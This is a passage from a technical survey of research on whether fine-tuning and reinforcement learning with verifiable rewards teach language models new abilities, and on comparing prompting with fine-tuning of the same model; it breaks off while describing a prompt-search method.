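It is possible to prove that fine-tuning can teach a network something absent from its pretraining, at least in a simple case. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied a network whose input x is a list of d numbers. Each neuron has a list of weights w, also called a feature, and outputs x·w if that is positive and zero otherwise. The correct answer is a sum of m + 1 such outputs:

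y = max(0, x·w₁) + … + max(0, x·wₘ₊₁).

Pretraining has already supplied the first m features. The network has one spare neuron, whose weights start very small and point in a random direction. Fine-tuning has to turn this neuron towards the missing feature without damaging the features from pretraining.

Two properties of the training protect the old features. First, the output weights, which set how much each neuron counts, adjust much faster than the features, so while the new feature is missing, the old neurons can compensate by counting for more or less, without turning. Second, a neuron's turning speed is inversely proportional to the square of its starting length. If the spare neuron is a hundredth as long as the others, it turns 10,000 times as fast under the same pressure from the training data. In the limit, only the spare neuron moves, and it finds the missing feature.

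The number of examples required is proportional to d and does not depend on m. A network that starts from random weights cannot learn the task from that many examples, because it has to find all the features at once. Pretraining therefore reduces the number of examples needed to learn the missing feature, even though the pretrained network does not already contain that feature.

The proof shows that fine-tuning can do more than bring out what is already there. It is weak evidence of how often fine-tuning adds features to a language model, because it covers a much simpler case. The network has two layers, the inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution, the features are all at right angles to one another, and exactly one feature is missing.

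In larger models it is harder to tell a new skill from a hidden one. Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six models that match images with text. One test was to match a picture to a description that lists its subject's attributes but leaves out the name. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the median scores were:

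| Training text | Matches without the name |
|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 29.9% |
| Names only | 32.2% |
| Names and attributes in one caption | 28.1% |
| Names and attributes kept apart | 35.6% |
| Names and attributes kept apart, with the name's contribution dropped half the time | 44.6% |

Adding attributes to ordinary captions did not help, probably because the names were enough to identify the pictures. In one model, replacing only the name in a full caption lowered the score by 73 to 91 points, while replacing only the attributes lowered it by 1 to 11. Separating attributes from names in training made the models better at using attributes, and also making the name unreliable improved the models further.

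Some gains faded as training went on. Names-only training on one collection of bird photographs raised a model's score on species outside that collection from about 13.9% to at least 15.6%. Almost none of that gain remained at the checkpoint (saved copy of the model) that scored best on the training species' names, which a developer would normally keep.

Onda and colleagues count any rise above the pretrained score as an acquired capability. But they measured that score with a fixed form of prompt, so a low score may mean only that the prompt failed to elicit a skill the model already had. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen in small image generators trained on large red, large blue and small red circles. Adjusting the networks' internal states could make them draw small blue circles much earlier in training than prompting could.

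### What fine-tuning costs the model

Fine-tuning on one task can make a model worse at others. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of OLMo-1B and tested them on 18 datasets. The tuned models sometimes lost knowledge of a field or the ability to do tasks they could do before. They also became more sensitive to the wording of the prompt, though this effect was smaller in checkpoints with more pretraining.

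Fine-tuning brought no improvement on datasets where the model already did well from pretraining, such as HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but it helped a great deal where pretraining had brought no visible progress, such as on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. On MNLI, later checkpoints also did better after fine-tuning than earlier ones, although their scores before fine-tuning were the same. The model had evidently kept learning something useful for the task during pretraining, even though its scores from prompting did not improve.

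The comparison is not quite fair to fine-tuning, because the researchers trained the model on 6,000 examples from MNLI but gave it only general instruction tuning for HellaSwag. Training on HellaSwag itself might have helped.

Newer work confirms that forgetting remains a problem and that preventing it can take a lot of training. When Lin and colleagues added more Wikipedia articles to the training set, the model recalled fewer of the facts it had been learning. Raising the learning rate thirtyfold gave it more capacity to learn but damaged its earlier abilities. Mixing in ordinary pretraining text restored those abilities and the lost facts. In the largest run, only 5,000 of the 200,000 training steps used the original target documents, while 97,500 used ordinary text, mainly to keep the model from getting worse.

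Fine-tuning sometimes suppresses an ability that the model seems to have forgotten. Jain and colleagues trained their story models to avoid twists, but 30 to 300 steps of retraining brought the twists back. This matters to someone who wants to remove an ability permanently, but it is little help to a firm whose fine-tuned model now gives wrong answers.

### Starting models that are too weak

The most direct way to test whether fine-tuning can make a model do any task is to fine-tune models that cannot do a task at all. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. They ranked the checkpoints by pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text, which is lower for stronger models. They used loss because models of different sizes but equal loss performed alike.

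On tests such as GSM8K and MMLU, weak checkpoints do no better than chance. Above a certain strength, accuracy starts to climb. Researchers call this emergence, and Snell and colleagues describe it with a bent line:

accuracy = B + A × max(E − L, 0).

L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, B is the floor, A is the slope of the climb, and E is the loss at which the climb begins. Fine-tuning raises E, so weaker models get off the floor. More training examples raise it further, roughly according to

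E = C + k × (log D)^α,

where D is the number of examples and C, k and α are constants for the task. Some invented values show how this works. With C = 1.6, k = 0.05, α = 1 and natural logarithms, the threshold moves like this:

| Examples | Pretraining loss must be below |
|---|---|
| 5, in a prompt | 1.68 |
| 500 | 1.91 |
| 7,500 | 2.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.29 |

A checkpoint with a loss of 2.0 would then fail both when prompted and when fine-tuned on 500 examples, but would begin to succeed with 7,500. A checkpoint with a loss of 2.4 would need almost 9 million examples.

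In the real experiments, the weakest checkpoints stayed at the performance floor even after fine-tuning on all the data, about 7,500 problems for GSM8K and 14,000 questions for MMLU. The floor rose slightly, which Snell and colleagues attribute mostly to trivial features of the training data. Fine-tuning therefore did not teach these models grade-school mathematics or the material on MMLU, even with what many firms would consider a lot of data.

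This does not show that the tasks were impossible for them. The same networks could do better after more pretraining, so their architecture was not the obstacle. In the formula, E keeps rising as D grows, provided k and α are positive, so every checkpoint would eventually perform above chance, though the amount of data needed would grow rapidly. Snell and colleagues also tested the formula by using fine-tuned models to predict the loss at which prompting would start to work, and their predictions were within 0.1 of the true value on all four tests. Nobody knows whether the formula holds for millions of examples, a scale at which there would be little meaningful difference between fine-tuning and more pretraining.

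Fine-tuning can help a less capable model when the task is easier. Sun and Dredze's model had only a billion weights, but fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples improved its MNLI score at every checkpoint they tried.

On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, training Llama 3.1 8B on 4 billion words of synthetic text raised its overall score from 6.0% to 26.8%, but putting the filings in the prompt gave 44.4%. On questions that mainly asked for information stated in the filings, training gave 66.2% and prompting gave 84.7%. Training therefore reached 78% of the prompted score on those questions, compared with 60% overall. Lin and colleagues conclude that having the documents in the prompt still works better when a question also requires reasoning. More or better synthetic text might close the gap, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

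In Jain and colleagues' letter-counting experiment, when every example could be solved by counting *a* and adding one, a model could fit the data without learning to count *b*. A larger dataset of such examples would not have helped. The remedy was to include examples on which this shortcut failed.

Facts that follow no pattern, like the parts supplier's depot assignments, set a stricter limit. Gekhman and colleagues found that, whatever they trained on, the model got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right. More examples of other facts won't change that, so the missing fact itself has to be supplied. Fine-tuning also can't remove the limit on what a fixed number of layers can compute in one pass. Most of the other failures look possible to fix, but a small firm may not be able to afford it.

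## Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the starting model

Fine-tuning on example answers requires a person or a stronger model to supply them. Reinforcement learning requires only a way to score the model's own answers, so it could in principle lead the model to solutions that nobody has shown it. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether this happens in practice or whether the training mostly makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

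### Learning from right and wrong answers

The dispute is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for example by comparing a final number with the known one or by running code against tests. A widely used version, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), repeats four steps:

1. Sample a group of answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16.
2. Score each answer 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails.
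3. Subtract the group's average score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Adjust the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

If two answers out of eight are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the weights.

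On hard problems, a group of attempts often contains no right answer. When a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 92% of its groups of eight attempts contain none. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts on 147 of 2,000 competition mathematics problems. Those problems contributed almost nothing to training until the researchers added guidance from a teacher.

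Reinforcement learning can stall when a model fails every attempt. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a puzzle on a graph with ten paths of ten nodes leading out from a centre. Several algorithms worked on a version with three paths of three nodes, but none worked on the larger one, even after the researchers adjusted them. The model learned the larger puzzle once the researchers changed the mix of training data.

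The firm's email sorter would not have this difficulty, because even random guesses would often be right. But each pass-or-fail mark gives the model at most 1 bit of information, so it would need a great many marked emails to learn a page of exceptions that someone could paste into the prompt.

### A better score without a new solution

If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, then

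pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 independent attempts succeeds, is about 92%. Training could therefore greatly improve single-attempt accuracy just by making rare successes common.

It could also lose solutions along the way. Suppose a model has a 1% chance on each of 100 problems, and after training it solves 60 of them half the time and the other 40 never:

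| Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% |
| 16 | 15% | 60% |
| 256 | 92% | 60% |

The trained model is better for anyone who uses the first answer, while the starting model is better only for someone who can run hundreds of attempts and pick out the right one.

### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found something close to this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They also tested models for programming and for questions about images, but those starting models had already been instruction-tuned. They usually sampled between 128 and 1,024 answers per problem.

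The trained models did better at k = 1, but the starting models caught up and overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Longer training made the loss larger, as these results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 held-out competition problems show:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
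| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. In contrast, a 7-billion-weight model trained by distillation, meaning it was fine-tuned on solutions written by DeepSeek R1, outperformed its base model at every k.

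The evidence that reinforcement learning adds little to what a model can do is stronger than the evidence that it always takes something away. With another of the algorithms tested, Qwen2.5-7B's pass@256 on the same held-out problems rose slightly, to 69.7%. Of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

### Sampling in place of training

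If reinforcement learning mainly makes already likely solutions more likely, sampling differently from the base model should give much of the same improvement. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by raising the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaling. An answer that was twice as likely as another then becomes 16 times as likely as the other.

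Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make sampling less random, applies the power to one token at a time instead. Suppose an answer can open with "A", which leads to one complete answer with a probability of 40%, or with "B", which leads to three with a probability of 20% each. With a power of 4, low-temperature sampling weights the openings by 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, so the model opens with "A" only 16% of the time. Applying the power to complete answers weights the openings by 0.4⁴ and 3 × 0.2⁴, so the model opens with "A" 84% of the time. This second method favours an opening that leads to one likely answer over an opening that leads to several less likely ones.

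There are far too many possible answers to compute these probabilities directly. Karan and Du's sampler writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far, rewrites everything after it, and then keeps or rejects the rewrite according to the base model's own probabilities. It does this ten times before starting the next block. The procedure takes almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were:

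| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Powers of complete answers | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO training on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Lowering the sampling temperature alone recovers two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH500, so much of that gain may come from making answers less random. *Power-SMC* (2026) later reached similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

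The result does not carry over to harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 120 AIME problems, on which training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 10.0% to 19.3%. On AIME problems, Karan and Du's sampler brought no consistent gain and more often produced repetitive text or no final answer. On MATH-500, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the training gain across three models. This share is probably smaller partly because Zhang and colleagues measured it from a baseline with a fairly low temperature.

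They then ran the base and trained models side by side. The base model wrote the answer, but wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed, they used the trained model's token. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, was enough to raise accuracy to 13.2%. The trained model also uses "Wait" often, but inserting it by a fixed rule reduced accuracy to 4.5%.

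So on these problems, training had taught the model which choice to make at particular points, and neither sharper sampling nor copying the trained model's mannerisms could reproduce that. It is less clear whether this is a new ability. At k = 256, the base and trained models both solved about 61% of the problems. The combination solved 67.5%, which was clearly better than the trained model, but its lead over the base model was not statistically certain.

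### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), GRPO training with randomly assigned rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of the gain from correct rewards on this benchmark evidently doesn't require learning any mathematics. But spurious rewards often failed to help models from the Llama 3 and OLMo2 families.

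Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which in GRPO limits the relative change in a token's probability in one update. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 2% can rise to only 2.4%, while one at 80% can rise to 96%. Random rewards push probabilities both up and down, but clipping limits these changes unevenly, so common behaviour can become more common. Qwen2.5-Math models often reason by writing code that they never run, and the share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%.

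*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews two other explanations. One is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's developers had acknowledged possible contamination. The other explanation is that clipping has too little effect to matter and that a strong starting model of any family can improve under random rewards.

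More recent experiments suggest that both the starting model and the prompt affect the result of training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that when models were trained with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens, the outcome depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the tokens. The same pattern appeared in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

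Random rewards are therefore a useful control. If they produce most of a gain, the correct rewards probably taught the model little. This matters for the whole dispute because Yue et al. and Karan and Du both relied partly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### Lucky guesses

Guessing can inflate a base model's score at large k even on the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. On average, 1,024 random guesses per problem would include the right answer for about 64% of the problems.

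In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a problem as solved only if at least one sampled answer had both the right result and correct reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. By this measure, a reinforcement-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B solved more problems than its base model at every number of samples per problem up to 1,024.

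The paper also explains why rewarding right answers can improve the reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10%, and 20% of a model's attempts reason correctly. The average score is then 0.26. Attempts with correct reasoning score on average 1.46 standard deviations above that, and those with flawed reasoning 0.36 below, so training strengthens correct reasoning even though only the answers are scored. The argument assumes that some attempts succeed and others fail, so it doesn't apply to problems the model never solves.

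Lucky guesses can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They checked the base model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. On the AIME, they found one for 5 of 6. They also found the same crossing curves in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test. A judge that marks down untidy but valid working could also favour the trained model.

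### Gains hidden by losses

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's pass@256 may fall even though it has learned to solve some new problems. If one of eight answers to a problem is right, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, which already puts pass@256 at almost 1. Further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it still makes the model's answers less varied. Most of ordinary training goes to such problems.

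Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved.

Chance explains some of the new solutions. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 0.2%, there is about a 60% chance that 256 attempts will all fail. The same model, unchanged, could then easily solve the problem in the next 256 attempts.

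An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Eight failures give no training signal when the group's average score is subtracted from each score. But if wrong answers score −1 and nothing is subtracted, training makes those particular mistakes less likely and shifts probability to other answers.

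Their full method gives most weight to such problems. On the 2025 AIME, its pass@256 was 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the base model and 46.7% after GRPO. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain over the base model is three problems. On three larger benchmarks, the method stayed within half a point of the base model. These results clearly show that the usual losses can be avoided, but they provide only slight evidence that the method lets the model solve many problems it couldn't solve before. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise reports that most of its method's advantage came from preserving the ability to solve problems the base model could sometimes solve.

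### Tasks that the starting model never solved

People who think reinforcement learning adds abilities often cite ProRL (Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model for much longer than usual. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), ProRL extended what the model could solve on tasks where its base model did poorly, particularly two-dimensional letter puzzles. But a model that does poorly on a task may still succeed occasionally, so Sun and colleagues looked for a task that a base model never solved.

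One experiment used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so the pretraining data could not have contained solutions in that form. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each.

Sun and colleagues first trained the model with pass-or-fail scores, but it did not improve. They then scored each program by the share of its tests that it passed. Improvement levelled off after about 100 steps with almost no fully correct programs, but the resulting model was a better starting point for further training. When they went back to pass-or-fail scores, fewer than 1% of the programs were fully correct for about 450 steps. Success then rose suddenly, and the final model solved all the test puzzles.

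The gain from reinforcement learning also depends on how far a task lies beyond pretraining. In a controlled study, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning raised pass@128 by up to 42% on tasks slightly harder than those in pretraining. It brought no gain on tasks that pretraining already covered or that were much too hard.

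As the model improves, a fixed set of problems will not stay at the edge of its ability. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) therefore used programs that generate new problems at adjustable difficulty. The method concentrates on difficulty settings where the current model sometimes succeeds, and varies them slightly to find harder ones. One task was to compute the exact probability of a result when rolling several dice. After 500 training steps, the model reached 71.8% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for the best alternative. On the hardest dice problems, it scored 20.7%, while the standard alternatives stayed below 5.5%.

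The standard methods stopped improving after 100 to 200 steps, so a short run, or one with a fixed set of problems, can make this training look much less capable than it is. The new method also kept improving on hard problems about finding the largest connected area in a grid. It made little progress on the harder levels of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and had no advantage on hard decimal arithmetic. Faro and colleagues compared training methods with one another but did not test whether the starting model could solve the hard levels given many attempts.

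### What would count as a new ability

Every step of this training depends on a success that the current model can find, but the current model keeps changing. After enough steps, it may find solutions that the starting model would practically never have produced. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how this can happen without any new individual skill. The chance of completing a long solution is the product of the chances of completing its steps. For a solution with 50 steps, assuming the steps are independent:

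| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of a complete solution | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 73% |
| 95% | 8% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 61% | Almost 100% |

Raising a model's success rate on each step from 80% to 99% only makes an existing skill more reliable. But on the whole problem, the model goes from almost certainly failing all 256 attempts to usually succeeding on the first. People could reasonably call this either sharpening or a new ability.

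Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, suggests separately measuring, before training, how often the model produces a complete solution and how reliably it performs each step when someone sets that step up for it. If complete solutions already occur, reinforcement learning can make them common. If the model can do the steps but never puts them together, successful training would be evidence that it has learned a new combination. If it can't do some of the steps, it probably needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, reinforcement learning could fail completely even when a model knew every step, until a modest number of worked examples made complete solutions possible.

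Studies of the networks' internals give mixed evidence. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose link with reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and significant by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training improves arithmetic by changing how the network chooses its final output, rather than how it represents errors internally. The first finding doesn't settle the question by itself, because a feature whose link with reasoning strengthens during training could be bringing out a skill the starting model already had.

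A convincing demonstration that reinforcement learning goes beyond the starting model would need a task that is practically impossible to solve by guessing and whose solutions are absent from earlier training data. The starting model should fail even with good prompts, worked examples, and about as many attempts as the training used. The trained model should succeed on new problems of the same kind, and training with random rewards should not produce the same gain.

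By this standard, Sun and colleagues have the strongest case, though pass@128 is too small a test. Their training sampled 768 programs per step, or about 346,000 over the 450 steps before the breakthrough. If each program had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a solution, about three solutions would have appeared in that many programs, but probably none in the 12,800 test attempts. The failure of pass-or-fail training from the original model is better evidence, since that run also sampled heavily and had too little success to learn from.

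Reinforcement learning can probably give a model abilities that no practical amount of sampling would find in the starting model, if the rewards lead to those abilities gradually. On ordinary mathematics benchmarks, the 2025 experiments mostly measured the more modest effect of making rare successes common. Those experiments do not establish a limit for reinforcement learning in general. Wen and colleagues note that cost had kept most studies to models of at most 32 billion weights, and many runs lasted only a few hundred steps.

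Today's much larger models have solved open mathematical problems, whose solutions could not have been in any training data. Models can therefore go beyond known solutions, but it is unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed. Stronger pretraining and very large numbers of attempts, combined with a reliable way to check proofs, could also produce such results. Separating these causes would require testing the model from before reinforcement learning with the same computing budget.

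## The same model prompted and fine-tuned

Whether a strong model makes task-specific fine-tuning unnecessary depends on how much better the model does after fine-tuning than with a good prompt. Few experiments isolate that difference. Many prompted one model and fine-tuned another, or gave one method more examples than the other.

A fair comparison uses the same starting model and labelled examples for both methods, and puts as much care into the prompt as into the training settings. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, add that the score must mean the same thing for both. Often it does not, as *ROSE* (2026) shows for systems that turn questions into database queries. Most of the fine-tuned systems had learned the style of the benchmark's queries, and a standard metric marked down prompted models for valid queries in a different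 style. On simple and moderate questions, this metric understated the prompted systems' performance by about four times as much as that of the fine-tuned ones.

The comparison should also report running costs, which are higher with a long prompt.

### Two early comparisons

In 2022, fine-tuning that took little computation appeared to beat prompting easily. In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) started from T0, a model with 11 billion weights, and trained only small vectors that rescale some of its internal values. With 20 to 70 examples per task, the fine-tuned model scored 72.4% across nine datasets. GPT-3, which is 16 times larger, scored 66.6% with a similar number of examples in its prompt. GPT-3 also needed over 1,000 times as much computation per answer, or about 30 times as much if it stored its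 processing of the examples and reused it. Training T0 for one task took about as much computation as answering 20 questions with GPT-3.

That comparison changed the model as well as the method. T0's developers had already fine-tuned it on many other tasks. Before any task-specific training, it matched GPT-3, scoring 66.9% with no examples in its prompt. Adding examples lowered its score. Task-specific fine-tuning therefore added 5.5 points, which is still a good gain for half an hour of training.

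Earlier studies had reported that prompted models coped better than fine-tuned ones with test questions unlike the examples, but most had compared very large prompted models with much smaller fine-tuned ones, such as GPT-3 with a model one five-hundredth of its size. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared the methods using seven sizes of one model family, OPT, from 125 million to 30 billion weights, with 16 examples for each method. The test included sentence pairs designed to mislead a model that judges meaning by shared words. At matched sizes, fine-tuned models generalised at least as well as prompted ones, and fine-tuning a model with 6.7 billion weights gave similar results to prompting one with 30 billion.

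The results varied a lot between runs and depended on which checkpoint the researchers kept. When they chose checkpoints by accuracy on ordinary questions, only the largest models generalised well. Fifty questions of the unfamiliar kind were enough to identify the checkpoints that generalised well.

### Thousands of examples in the prompt

OPT's context window held only 2,048 tokens, so a prompt could fit at most a few dozen examples. Newer models can fit whole training sets in the prompt. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024) was among the first papers to report that results on difficult tasks can keep improving as the prompt grows to hundreds or thousands of examples.

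Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, measured the effect on tasks much like the firm's email sorting. They used three versions of Llama-2-7B that can read about 4,000, 32,000 and 80,000 tokens. On the four datasets with 50 or more labels, that is room for roughly 150–200, 1,200–1,600 and 2,900–3,900 examples. The best accuracy with randomly chosen examples was:

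| Dataset | Number of labels | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 80,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (question types) | 6 | 82.3% | 93.1% | 90.0% |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4% | 75.6% | 77.2% |
| NLU (requests to an assistant) | 68 | 76.9% | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Banking-77 (bank customers' questions) | 77 | 56.4% | 82.4% | 88.1% |
| Clinic-150 (requests of many kinds) | 151 | 60.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

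With the longest-reading version, going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points.

With the same small set of examples, prompting generally beat LoRA, and on most datasets LoRA never caught up, even with more examples. Full fine-tuning usually did best when it had far more examples than fit in the prompt. On Clinic-150, neither kind of fine-tuning beat prompting with the same number of examples. The setup may have put fine-tuning at a disadvantage, because Bertsch and colleagues attached a new output layer, and a layer with 151 outputs takes a lot of data to train. They note that a firm might still prefer fine-tuning on 4,096 examples to prompting with 1,000, because the fine-tuned model's answers are much cheaper.

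A long prompt seems to help mainly because it is more likely to contain an example close to the new question. The model did almost as well when each example could attend only to a few nearby ones, as long as the question could attend to all of them. Using a keyword search to pick examples similar to each question also helped much less as the prompt grew. On Banking-77, its advantage over random choice fell from 51.5 points with one example to 4.9 with 1,500. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) likewise found on 18 datasets that having enough examples to fill the prompt had become more important than choosing them well.

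In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) separated tasks that a model can solve by looking up a similar example from tasks that require understanding all the examples together. The best models did well on lookup tasks with up to 64,000 tokens of examples, but many models got much worse on the other tasks at only 16,000 tokens.

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that if all the examples fit in the prompt and the model's internal state retains what they convey, fine-tuning can improve results only by as much as the model loses by using that information badly. By this account, when fine-tuning beats prompting with the same examples, the prompted model did not make full use of them.

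### Learning a pattern from examples alone

Ghosh and colleagues ran the most carefully matched comparison so far. They invented small languages with strict rules for forming strings, so no model could have seen the languages in pretraining. In one language, a certain symbol always expands into either "3 1" or "1 2 3". The models received example strings but no instructions.

The researchers compared the methods by measuring how often a model gave a higher probability to a valid string than to one made invalid by a single edit. Guessing would score 0.5. They tested 18 base models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, choosing the best number of training passes for fine-tuning and the best number of repetitions of the examples for prompting.

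Every model scored above 0.99 when fine-tuned on enough examples, such as 512. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, model families averaged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Most models also scored higher with fine-tuning when both methods used the same number of examples, and the gap grew as that number rose. A few models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, did nearly as well when prompted.

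Fine-tuning had no advantage once the researchers changed the language's rules. Both methods performed adequately with one changed rule but badly with more. Prompting's performance also depended on which tokens the language used, and was worst with tokens that were rare in pretraining.

These results apply to tasks where examples are the only way to convey the rule. The experiment excluded written instructions, which are the main advantage of a prompt for a job like email sorting. It also excluded instruction-tuned models, which most firms use.

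### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Prompting often does better than fine-tuning when a task requires working out the consequences of new information. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents and, separately, put the same documents in its prompt. In both cases, they then asked the model questions that the documents answered only indirectly.

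In one test, a model was fine-tuned on sentences that gave an invented celebrity's name and then a description, such as the film the person had directed. It then had to pick the right name from four when given the description. Guessing would score 25%, but the fine-tuned model scored almost zero because it picked names that had appeared as answers in training. With the same sentences in the prompt, the model was almost always right.

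Other tests used nonsense words to keep pretraining from helping. The model had to conclude that all troff are yomp from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". The fine-tuned model did better than chance on such deductions, but the prompted model did much better. Prompting had a smaller advantage in a larger set of 2,200 short articles about 110 invented categories. The fine-tuned model could reverse some of the facts in these articles, perhaps because other sentences supported the same conclusion. Both methods did poorly when the articles gave only one fact about a category.

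Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to improve fine-tuning. Before training, they had a language model rephrase each sentence and restate it in reverse. They also showed it all the training documents and asked it to write out what followed from each one. Adding this text to the training set made fine-tuning work as well as prompting, and in many cases better. All the conclusions came from the original documents, so the model gained no outside information.

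The rewriting instructions included examples of reversing sentences, and several of the tests measured that skill. A firm writing such instructions would have to guess what kinds of conclusions its users will need. The main experiments also covered only one model, and nonsense words may have made the prompted version look worse than it would on ordinary text.

This is consistent with the experiments on invented languages. Ghosh and colleagues tested models on more examples of the same pattern, while Lampinen and colleagues tested them on conclusions that no training example stated. Sorting more emails like the labelled ones resembles Ghosh's test, while answering questions about how two of the firm's policies interact resembles Lampinen's.

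### Searching for a better prompt

A fair comparison requires a well-chosen prompt, and software can now do much of the choosing. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a search that works roughly as follows:

1. Pick a prompt from a pool of candidates. Every prompt that does best on at least one problem stays eligible, unless another candidate makes it redundant.
2. Run the model with that prompt on a few training problems. Record its reasoning, its scores and any written feedback, such as an error message.
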